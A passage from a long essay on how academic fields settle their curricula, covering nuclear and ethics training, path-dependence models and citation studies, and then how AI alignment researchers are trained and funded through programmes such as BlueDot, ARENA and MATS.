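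A 1960 report by the American Nuclear Society and the engineering educators contained an early list of this kind. Universities had been starting nuclear courses in whichever department had a willing professor, and employers could not tell what graduates of these courses would know. In response, the report declared nuclear engineering a separate branch of engineering and listed six areas of expertise. University departments could cite the declaration when arguing for their own degree and use the list to decide what to teach.

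ABET's recent criteria for nuclear degrees are still similar in form to the 1960 list. They require nuclear physics, the behaviour of radiation in matter, fuel cycles, measurement and design. Like that list, they do not name accidents or risk assessment as separate topics.

Universities taught risk assessment despite the omission, because "design" is such a broad heading that professors could add fault trees to their courses without changing any official definition. By contrast, the CNSS standards were so detailed that Steve's courses had to follow them closely. The drawback of broad headings is that nobody has to add the new material, so a department could in principle keep its accreditation while teaching very little about how reactors fail.

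### Training operators after Three Mile Island

After operators made mistakes at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission severely criticised their training. Later that year the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which went on to accredit training at every American nuclear plant. In 1985 it set up a National Academy for Nuclear Training, with an independent board to make the final decisions on accreditation.

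The board does not work mainly from a list of topics. It asks whether a plant follows a method called the systematic approach to training, which has five steps:

1. Analyse the job that the trainee will do.
2. Turn the analysis into learning objectives.
3. Design and run the training to meet those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have met them.
5. Watch how trained staff perform at work, and revise the training accordingly.

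Suppose the job analysis finds that operators must recognise a relief valve that has stuck open. The training objective might be to diagnose this from temperature and pressure readings, even when the control panel shows the valve as shut. Trainees practise on a simulator and take a test. If operators at the plant later confuse this fault with another, the trainers can change the exercise without waiting for a national committee to revise a syllabus.

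In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that relied on the industry's accreditation. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC's 1993 rule made the five-step method compulsory for nine kinds of plant staff. Plants still usually comply through accreditation, although the NRC examines and licenses reactor operators itself.

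American reactors have run far more reliably since the early 1980s. Training probably helped, but their owners also improved equipment and maintenance, and had strong financial reasons to keep the plants running. The Institute keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether control room operators perform better at plants with better training departments.

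### Ethics committees and the people on them

Hospital accreditors asked for even less. Their 1992 standards required an ethics committee or an equivalent way of handling ethical problems, but did not specify what its members should know or how they should reason. Few hospitals could ignore this, because accreditation was how they usually qualified for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Many large hospitals already had a committee, so the requirement mainly got the others to comply and made it risky to let an existing committee lapse.

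In a national survey that Ellen Fox and colleagues published in 2007, about 81 percent of general hospitals, and every hospital with more than 400 beds, had a service that gave advice on ethical problems in particular cases. But the typical service had handled only three cases in the previous year. About two thirds of the people giving advice were doctors or nurses, and only 41 percent had learned to do it under formal supervision. Accreditation had led most hospitals to offer ethical advice without ensuring that the advisers had much training or practice.

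Bioethicists have argued since the 1990s about whether to certify the advisers known as ethics consultants. In 1998 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities published a list of the knowledge and skills they should have, but decided against certification. Twenty years later it introduced a certification exam. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience, and those who pass may call themselves certified healthcare ethics consultants. Certification is voluntary, though a hospital can make it a condition of employment.

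Supporters of examining ethics consultants point out that a consultant may influence whether a patient stays on a ventilator, and that nearly everyone else involved in the patient's care has had to prove some competence. An examination can at least exclude people who don't know the law on refusing treatment.

Opponents, among them the sociologist Charles Bosk, have doubted that a profession should license or certify this kind of work. A certificate suggests that its holder has expert knowledge of the right answer, which many consultants deny having. Certification could also make fluency in one vocabulary, most likely that of the four principles, a requirement for entering the field. And a multiple-choice exam cannot show how a candidate would behave with an angry family. This last objection seems the strongest, given how many hospital conflicts begin with poor communication.

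There is some evidence that good ethics consultation helps. In a randomised trial of 551 intensive-care patients in seven hospitals, published in 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues found that offering consultation reduced the time dying patients spent on life support without changing the overall death rate. However, they did not compare certified consultants with uncertified ones.

### Fixing the topics or fixing the method

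The NSA's knowledge units and ABET's criteria both specify content, but to very different degrees. The nuclear industry's accreditors specify a process for choosing content, and the hospital commission required little more than that a committee exist. The NSA's research designation depends mainly on results, so a university can change all its lectures and still keep it. Cole (2026), in *University of Virginia Earns Renewal of Prestigious NSA Cybersecurity Research Designation*, lists measures that include doctoral education, publications and outside funding, with yearly reports and a full renewal every five years.

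Lists are most useful when a subject is short of experienced teachers. A new lecturer at a community college can build a respectable security degree from the NSA's units, but would get little help from an instruction to analyse the job and revise the course. Lists become a burden later, when teachers know more than the lists cover and still have to map their courses to them.

A fixed process adapts better, but only if people can tell when the teaching has failed. Nuclear trainers can jam a valve in a simulator and see how the crew responds. Security teachers can have students defend a network against a practice attack, although next year's real attackers may use other methods. Ethics consultants are the hardest to assess, because two experienced consultants can watch the same meeting with a family and disagree about whether it went well.

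## How early choices become hard to reverse

Purdue's staff still thought poorly of the NSA's programme in 2010, but the university rejoined it that year because other funders had begun to use its list. Economists have studied such traps since the 1980s, mostly in technologies such as keyboards and video recorders. Their theory explains how a textbook or method could come to dominate a subject without being the best available, but their critics have shown that it takes a lot of evidence to prove this has happened.

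### Path dependence, lock-in and ordinary agreement

An outcome is *path-dependent* if it depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. The same people with the same options could have reached a different outcome. *Lock-in* occurs when an early choice persists because switching has become difficult or expensive, even if a better option is available.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. If one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, other drivers join that side for safety until everyone uses it. The result is path-dependent, and no driver can change it alone. It may be harmless, since the other side might have been no better.

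Teachers can all make the same choice without being locked into it. They might all assign the same book because it is free, and easily drop it next term. They might also agree because the evidence would have led them to the same place from any starting point. Students in the United States, Britain and Canada all learned the same physics of the chain reaction, and reactors based on different physics would not have worked. But the three countries organised nuclear engineering differently, which suggests that the evidence did not settle how to organise it. Comparing places that started separately is therefore a good way to tell path dependence from justified agreement, though these three shared so many people and documents that they were only partly separate.

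### How a syllabus reinforces itself

Suppose a third of the teachers in a new subject happen to use the same textbook. Their students who become teachers assign it too, because they know it well and have kept their notes. When a professional society writes an examination, it bases the questions on what most courses cover. Employers who cannot judge the subject ask for the examination, or even for the book, as Iowa State did in 1960. Students then look for courses that prepare them for those jobs.

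Reviewers can also make early choices harder to reverse. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that reviewers with too much to read judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by presenting their ideas as extensions of famous papers, and may avoid ideas that don't fit.

Each person in this chain has a sensible reason to choose what others have chosen, even if they don't believe the book is the best one. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, gives the similar example of a railway, which benefits from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. But any step in the chain can be weak or missing. Purdue, for example, saw no demand from employers for the government's training standards.

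### Two urns

A simple model shows why the strength of the reinforcement matters so much. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and each colour represents a textbook. A new teacher draws a ball at random, adopts that book, and returns the ball with another of the same colour. The next teacher does the same. The mathematicians George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger described this kind of urn in 1923.

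The chance that the first three teachers all draw red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The urn then holds four red balls and one blue, so three lucky draws have raised the chance of drawing red from 1/2 to 4/5.

As more teachers arrive, red's share settles because each new ball changes it less. After three reds and no blues, the probability that red's final share is no more than *x* is *x*⁴. The probability that red ends with more than half the urn is therefore 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16.

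Under this rule the shares settle, but the rule does not produce a monopoly. With four red balls out of five, red's share rises to 5/6 with probability 4/5 and falls to 4/6 with probability 1/5. Red's expected share stays at 4/5, so the leader's share has no tendency to grow. Even after three reds, red has only about a 4 percent chance of ending with more than 99 percent of the urn.

Now suppose that teachers favour the popular book more strongly than its share alone would justify, perhaps because the examination covers only the leading book. If *s* is red's current share, let the next teacher choose red with probability

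s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

At a share of 0.8, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

| Red's current share | Chance of red, first rule | Chance of red, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Any lead now tends to grow, and eventually every teacher chooses the same book. After three reds, there is about a 76 percent chance that no teacher will ever choose blue again, whereas under the first rule somebody is certain to.

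Mathematicians have studied a general urn model, in which the chance of adding a colour can depend in any way on its current share. According to the review *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups found this model independently, including Arthur and two colleagues in 1983.

Suppose blue is the better book, and under the second rule teachers would choose it twice as often as red if the two were equally popular. The formula becomes s² / (s² + 2(1 − s)²), and red still tends to gain ground once its share is above two thirds. At a share of 0.8, blue would need to be more than four times as attractive as red to start catching up, and at 0.95 more than 19 times. An early reformer can therefore succeed with a modest improvement that would be too small later.

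Real teachers are less stuck than this. They can change books or use two, and a leading book can improve, as Beauchamp and Childress's did when they took ideas from their critics. The square in the formula is also only an assumption. One could test which rule better fits a real subject by comparing the leading book's share among new courses with its share among existing ones. If 60 percent of existing courses use a book, for example, and about 60 percent of new ones do too, the first rule fits better. If 70 percent of new ones use it, the subject may be heading for a monopoly.

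### Arthur's argument

Arthur wanted to know how small accidents could decide which technology wins a market. In his 1983 model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer gets five extra points of value from the one they prefer, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one point to its value. While A and B are roughly level, buyers follow their own taste. Once A is six adoptions ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. Because the buyers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get six ahead, after 36 choices on average.

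Arthur drew four conclusions about markets like this. The winning technology may be worse than the losing one, and a small subsidy may not be enough to dislodge it. An observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict which technology will win. Early accidents do not average out, although they would if each technology became less attractive with use.

The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became famous. In an essay on it, Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations and notes that it appears on many economics and business syllabuses. It includes a table of payoffs that shows how an inferior technology could win:

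| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That makes A slightly more attractive to the second buyer, who chooses it too, and so on. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead.

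### When is persistence a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but deny that this shows markets have failed. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three claims that they think other economists had confused. An early choice may persist without doing any harm. It may turn out to be worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known at the time. Or it may persist although people knew of a better alternative and had a feasible way to adopt it. They call these first-, second- and third-degree path dependence, and count only the third as a failure. Keeping the old choice is not a mistake if the cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to agree, would exceed the gain.

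Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that the third kind should be rare. If buyers know Arthur's whole table and expect 100 adoptions, they can all choose B from the start. If someone owns B, they can sell it cheaply to early buyers and recover the money later. In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis add that an inferior technology can win in this way only if it is more attractive at first and its rival gains faster from wider use, so that the rival's payoff eventually overtakes its own.

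Much of the dispute concerns two cases. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY although August Dvorak's layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that most of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from Dvorak, who had supervised the US Navy study that favoured it. David rejected their account. The other case is the victory of VHS video recorders over Sony's Betamax, which many people considered technically better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that picture quality was about the same, but VHS tapes could record for longer. Betamax lost despite a head start of about two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lead decides everything.

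Their objection is strong for products that companies own and sell, but weaker for ideas. Arthur's 1983 model covered technologies that were open to everyone and that nobody could price, and it explicitly excluded patented ones. Most academic methods are open in this way. Nobody owns fault trees or the four principles of bioethics, so nobody can profit by paying the first teachers to adopt a rival. Foundations sometimes pay instead, as the Olin Foundation did when it funded law schools to teach law and economics. Foresight may not help much either, because Arthur's 1989 article found that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. For example, a teacher who expects everyone else to keep the old examination has good reason to keep teaching for it.

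Liebowitz and Margolis themselves were less confident about choices made outside markets. They thought law might be vulnerable because it develops from earlier law, and new legal ideas have no exact equivalent of an entrepreneur who can get rich by selling something better. The same could be true of a syllabus that each generation of teachers adapts from the last.

### A test for academic fields

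Their standard can be turned into four questions about any textbook, method or list of topics:

1. What specific alternative could people have chosen?
2. What evidence did they have, or could they easily have obtained, that it was better?
3. Would the benefit have exceeded the cost of new materials, retraining and renewed accreditation?
4. Did the old choice persist because others were using it? In particular, would most teachers have switched if they had expected everyone else to?

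To call something harmful lock-in, we need an answer to the first question, good evidence for the second, and a yes to the third and fourth. If only the evidence is missing, researchers should compare the alternatives before anyone campaigns for a change.

Reactor designers relied on design-basis accidents in the early 1960s, but this was not lock-in, because General Electric had tried to calculate the odds of an accident and failed. The four principles of bioethics have had rivals for decades, but nobody has shown that any rival leads to better decisions. The NSA's course mapping is the strongest candidate for lock-in in the three histories. Steve, a former centre director, saw his university rework carefully planned courses to fit the mapping. But the evidence that the original plan was better is mainly his opinion, and the NSA designation did bring in students.

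It is hard to judge whether a field has settled on the worse of two methods, because the people best placed to compare them usually learned one of them as students. Evidence from outside the field helps, as when cash-machine fraud showed that security designers had prepared for the wrong attackers. A field without such measurable losses can keep using a worse method for longer without anyone being able to prove that it is worse.

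A choice that was reasonable when no alternative existed becomes a mistake once somebody develops a better one that teachers have the means to adopt. People who defend an old syllabus by explaining why it was sensible at the beginning therefore still need to explain why it should be kept.

### Large fields and stable canons

Chu and Evans tested whether growth makes a field's most-cited papers harder to displace. They analysed 90.6 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, and 1.8 billion citations among them. For each subject and year, they counted the new papers and examined which older papers the new ones cited.

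The most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25, where 1 would mean an identical order. In a field with 100,000 new papers a year, it was 0.74. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field had about 10,000 new papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it had 100,000.

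New papers were also less likely to replace old ones in larger fields. Chu and Evans used a measure that counts a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. By this measure, 49 percent of papers were disruptive when a field published 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 percent when it published 100,000.

Large fields also tend to be older, so age might explain some of this. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year. On this measure, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add about 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the simpler comparison, so size probably matters, but less than the simpler comparison suggests.

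Their results also suggest that crowding changes the habits of experienced researchers, who don't simply repeat what they learned as students. In electrical engineering, individual researchers cited the leading papers more often as the field grew, and the field's size when they published mattered far more than its size when they began their careers. However, the study did not record what anyone had been taught.

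A stable list of citations does not prove that research has stalled. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure protein. It ranked first every year from 1982, but Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly stagnated since then. Researchers can keep citing a standard laboratory method while changing their minds about what they study with it.

*Pandora's Box* (2023) describes a later study that found a similar slowdown. Its researchers examined 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and repeated the analysis on four other collections with about 20 million papers. They found that innovation had not grown in step with research. They too judged novelty by how a paper changed later citations. This method can exaggerate a decline if old records are incomplete, because a paper whose references are missing from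 the database will look highly disruptive.

### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Citation patterns cannot show what would have happened without the established leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

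"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" compared 3,076 small subfields in which a leading scientist had worked before dying with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. It identified the subfields using keywords and the words in papers' titles and abstracts. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so a difference afterwards was probably due to the loss of the scientist.

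After the scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main questions, but drew more on ideas from elsewhere and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent.

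Few of the dead scientists had directly controlled funding or publication. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge such prominent people. The increase in outsiders' papers after a death was largest where the scientist had been most eminent. It seemed smaller where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or held influential positions, but those differences were often uncertain.

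The newcomers moved their effort from other topics, which may have lost good work as a result. They did not publish more in total or overturn the subfields they entered. The study is good evidence that established leaders influence who enters a subfield, but it does not show whether science as a whole was better off once those leaders were gone.

### Small and new fields

Both studies examined research, not textbooks, examinations or syllabuses, and teaching may not follow the same pattern. A small field's leading papers could change every year while every course still began with the same three readings, and teachers in a large field could experiment freely even if its researchers cited the same papers for decades.

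Chu and Evans found that rankings change quickly in small fields, but a small field's choices could still have lasting effects. They could not rule out that new fields try several directions, settle on a productive canon and grow because of it. In that case, a field would make the important choice while it was still small, before the stability that Chu and Evans measured had appeared.

Azoulay and colleagues studied a large, well-funded part of American science with thousands of specialised subfields, and they warn against applying their results to other kinds of research. In a new field, one prominent person might have more influence than any of the 452 scientists they studied, or outsiders might find it easier to enter because there is less to learn. They also suggest that gatekeeping could help a field early on by giving its members shared assumptions and methods to build on. They could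 not test this with their data, because the benefit would come years before the deaths they studied.

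## Who trains and funds alignment researchers

Alignment is still small enough for a few gatekeepers to have a large influence. In an interview BlueDot Impact published in October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Many newcomers train on short courses and fellowships that non-profits run outside universities. Coefficient Giving funds several of these programmes and will probably provide about half of the field's philanthropic money in 2026.

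### From a student group to a job

A student might start by joining a campus group. Kairos, which began in 2024, pays and advises the students who run these groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains that Kairos took over this work from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Kairos says it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025.

Anyone can also apply for a free online course from BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022, and more than 10,000 have now taken its courses. That total includes people who took courses on governance and biosecurity, and does not show how many later changed careers. BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and work on AI safety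 or biosecurity full time.

People who can already program may go on to ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. This five-week course in London teaches them to build neural networks, study their inner workings, train them by trial and error, and test what they can do. ARENA (2026) reported 571 applications for its summer 2026 course. It used a coding test and interviews to select people and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures), and 26 people finished. They rated their own skill at studying a network's inner workings at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks.

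These ratings measure confidence, and the job figures are also weak evidence that the course works. Six finishers were going on to full-time jobs in the field, but all had secured them before the course started. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those opportunities arose directly from being at ARENA or in the building it shares with other safety groups.

Open Philanthropy granted ARENA £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. The last course of that grant period had 29 participants (ARENA, 2026). Each place cost about £9,700 if the grant paid for three courses of that size, or about £14,600 if it paid for two.

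The next step is often a mentored research fellowship. MATS, among the best known, is independent of any university and runs mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a 10-to-12-week programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, many from AI companies and research institutes. For winter 2027, MATS (2026) is offering fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing.

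Competition for places is severe. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous group. A language model removed the weakest applications and scored the rest, and about 600 people went on to apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. On the largely experimental "empirical" track, the score was:

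0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants each get 8 out of 10 for everything, but one has studied language models and the other fish populations, the first scores 8.0 and the second 6.4. Even with a 10 for research skills, the second applicant would score only 7.0.

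This is a reasonable way to find people who can produce something in twelve weeks. But it works against outsiders, who can bring valuable ideas from elsewhere, as Azoulay and colleagues found. MATS welcomes people with no AI safety experience, and mentors make the final choice, but a low score can stop an applicant from reaching a mentor.

Some fellows then choose from projects devised by company researchers. For the largest group of mentors, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere propose projects. Fellows try some for about a week and then state their preferences. Whoever proposed a project becomes its main mentor. Fellows can also propose their own projects. Other mentors work differently. For example, one who studies the mathematical theory of trustworthy AI agrees on a topic with each fellow during the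 first two weeks.

After the main programme, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of those who did. Others take jobs at companies or institutes, or begin or resume doctorates. MATS reports that 75 percent of fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of them might have done so anyway, since MATS selects people who already want to work in these fields.

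In a 2025 survey, 123 former fellows told MATS how the programme had helped them, though MATS (2026) warns that successful fellows were more likely to reply. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The fellowship therefore seems to work partly as a credential, even though nobody has accredited it.

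### How one curriculum spreads

Local groups can teach these courses instead of designing their own. AI Safety Montréal, a community organisation, is running three free programmes in late 2026, each for about a dozen people. Its *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum over five Monday evenings, and its *Frontier AI Governance course* follows another BlueDot curriculum over six Tuesdays. The group recruits its own students and facilitators, and neither is an official BlueDot course.

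The third programme, AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, uses ARENA's materials over 14 Saturdays. An instructor helps students choose the parts they need, using the curriculum of another programme, TARA, as a guide. TARA had developed a 14-week, part-time course for people who could not leave their jobs or families, and its *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* gives the operating details so that others can copy the course. A three-week course based on ARENA's curriculum also ran in New York in July 2026, according to the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*.

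Copying a course is easy, since a local group needs a room and a competent facilitator but not an expert who can write a syllabus. Copying also leads people who have never met to learn from the same readings and exercises. So far the lock-in is weak, because no accreditor requires the Montréal group to use BlueDot's readings, and the group could replace them next term. BlueDot also revises its material often, and it updated the governance course in September 2026. But BlueDot's small staff can now influence what is taught in classes they do not run.

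The funder's priorities can also reach newcomers through a course. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. The last unit of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course assigns Coefficient's list of projects it wants people to start. The list helps people looking for work, and newcomers also learn from it early on what the largest funder will pay for.

### Where the money comes from

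According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

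Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the best overall picture of the philanthropic money, though many of the bulletin's figures are estimates. Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated it on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
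| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | about $17m | $53m |
| **Total** | **about $566m** | **about $1,850m** |

On these figures, Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will give about 54 percent in 2026. Both percentages are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and some totals include other causes, such as animal welfare. Manifund also counts more of Coefficient's grants than Coefficient does under its own narrower heading, but with the narrower figure, Coefficient's 2025 share would still be about 69 percent. The table leaves out governments and the research that AI companies do themselves.

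Concentration has also fallen less than it appears, because money from one of Coefficient Giving's main donors reaches the field through other funders too. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 Moskovitz separately provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and he also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons. But Coefficient now advises other donors as well, and in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from them across all its causes.

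Few people make these funding decisions. Coefficient has sped up its process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute. It has also used MATS to train junior grantmakers, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows the chance to investigate grants and help shape the funder's future calls for proposals.

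Governments provide less money but reach more universities. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists the other backers, among them Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

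The government promised a second round for that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, is not accepting applications for its doctoral fellowship this autumn while it reconsiders the programme. A doctorate takes several years, so it needs steadier funding than MATS, which a student can finish on one grant.

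In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on how AI systems work internally, how to control them and how to make them robust. Its second call, which closed to initial proposals in November 2026, offered about $1.5 million for a year's work. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) presents the programme as a way to study national security problems that private industry neglects because they have no immediate commercial use. According to the programme's report from DARPA (2026), eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that helped set its research challenges. This is an odd way to find out what industry neglects, although the companies do know a lot about current systems.

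AI companies and foundations linked to them are also becoming larger funders. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In June the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It had not published a list of the grants by 1 November, so outsiders could not judge which questions it favoured.

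### What universities need from companies

A funder's interests can greatly affect what university researchers study. One recent example is Carnegie Mellon University's centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), which Coefficient Giving funds. The centre welcomes experiments on today's systems but warns that studying only those systems could distract researchers from future problems, which it aims to identify in advance. A company with a product to sell next year would have little reason to fund this work.

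Mace AI, an AI security company, is paying for a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory at the University of Virginia in 2026–27. Mace tests its customers' AI agents by attacking them as a hacker would, and the student will study how to explain and evaluate such systems. The company's chief scientist, Greg Frank, said in the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) that top universities generate ideas the company could not produce alone. The arrangement suits both sides, but Mace decides each year whether to renew it, and a student who needs the renewal may hesitate to study a question the company has no use for.

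Universities also depend on companies for things that are hard to buy with an ordinary research grant:

- **Models.** Academics can examine the inside of a model if its developer has released it. They usually have to study the strongest commercial models through an API, a connection that lets them send requests and read the replies.
- **Computing power.** The Alignment Project offers computing and API credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Amazon supplied £5 million of cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).
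- **Staff.** Twelve of ARENA's 26 finishers in summer 2026 held or were studying for doctorates, and many of the academics on the course hoped to leave academia. Coefficient is encouraging the organisations it funds to pay more to attract talented people, which will make it harder for universities to keep them.
- **Unpublished findings.** Companies decide what to reveal about their own systems. The governance course in Montréal assigns OpenAI's description of its GPT-6 Astra model, and neither the students nor their facilitators can check it against the company's internal records.

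Nuclear engineering had similar problems in the 1950s, but the Atomic Energy Commission could ease them by declassifying documents and lending universities equipment, because it controlled both. AI models belong to several competing companies, and no single body controls them all. Fellowships with company mentors probably pass on some unwritten knowledge, much as the reactor schools did, but only to a few people at a time.

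Some academics also hold a position at an AI company. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and, as Transformer noted in 2025, sits on OpenAI's board. He also advises the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund. An adviser who knows both academia and industry can be very useful, but the UK government's list of advisers gave only his university post, so readers could not judge whether his OpenAI role mattered.

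### Who chooses the questions

The main worry about this system is that a few funders and employers decide which questions people are trained to work on. ARENA looks for applicants who are likely to pursue AI safety. MATS favours those whose research is already close to its projects, many of which are proposed by mentors from companies. Graduates then apply to those companies for jobs, or to Coefficient for grants. Each choice is sensible by itself, but if neither the companies nor Coefficient values a question, few newcomers will train to work on it, and the lack of good papers may then make it look unpromising.

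Some funders have tried to protect their independence. Coefficient now invests in AI companies but, by default, gives its shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules help prevent commercial bias, but honest grantmakers can still all overlook the same things.

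The usual reply to the worry about bias is that the field would barely exist without these funders. Coefficient has supported the student groups as well as BlueDot and ARENA, and few universities offered anything similar when it started. Muehlhauser took much the same view of the early funders of bioethics. The funders have also paid for a variety of research. The Carnegie Mellon centre does conceptual work that most companies would not do, and the Alignment Project's grants include economics and cognitive science.

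This reply was probably right about the field's first years, but it is weaker now. The fund received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, which suggests that many more researchers would work on alignment than it could support. Some applicants may have added the word "alignment" to an existing project to get funding, and reviewers may have had good reasons to reject many of the others. Even so, funders who were once just creating a field are now also choosing among hundreds of people who have their own research questions.

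## What alignment courses and textbooks teach

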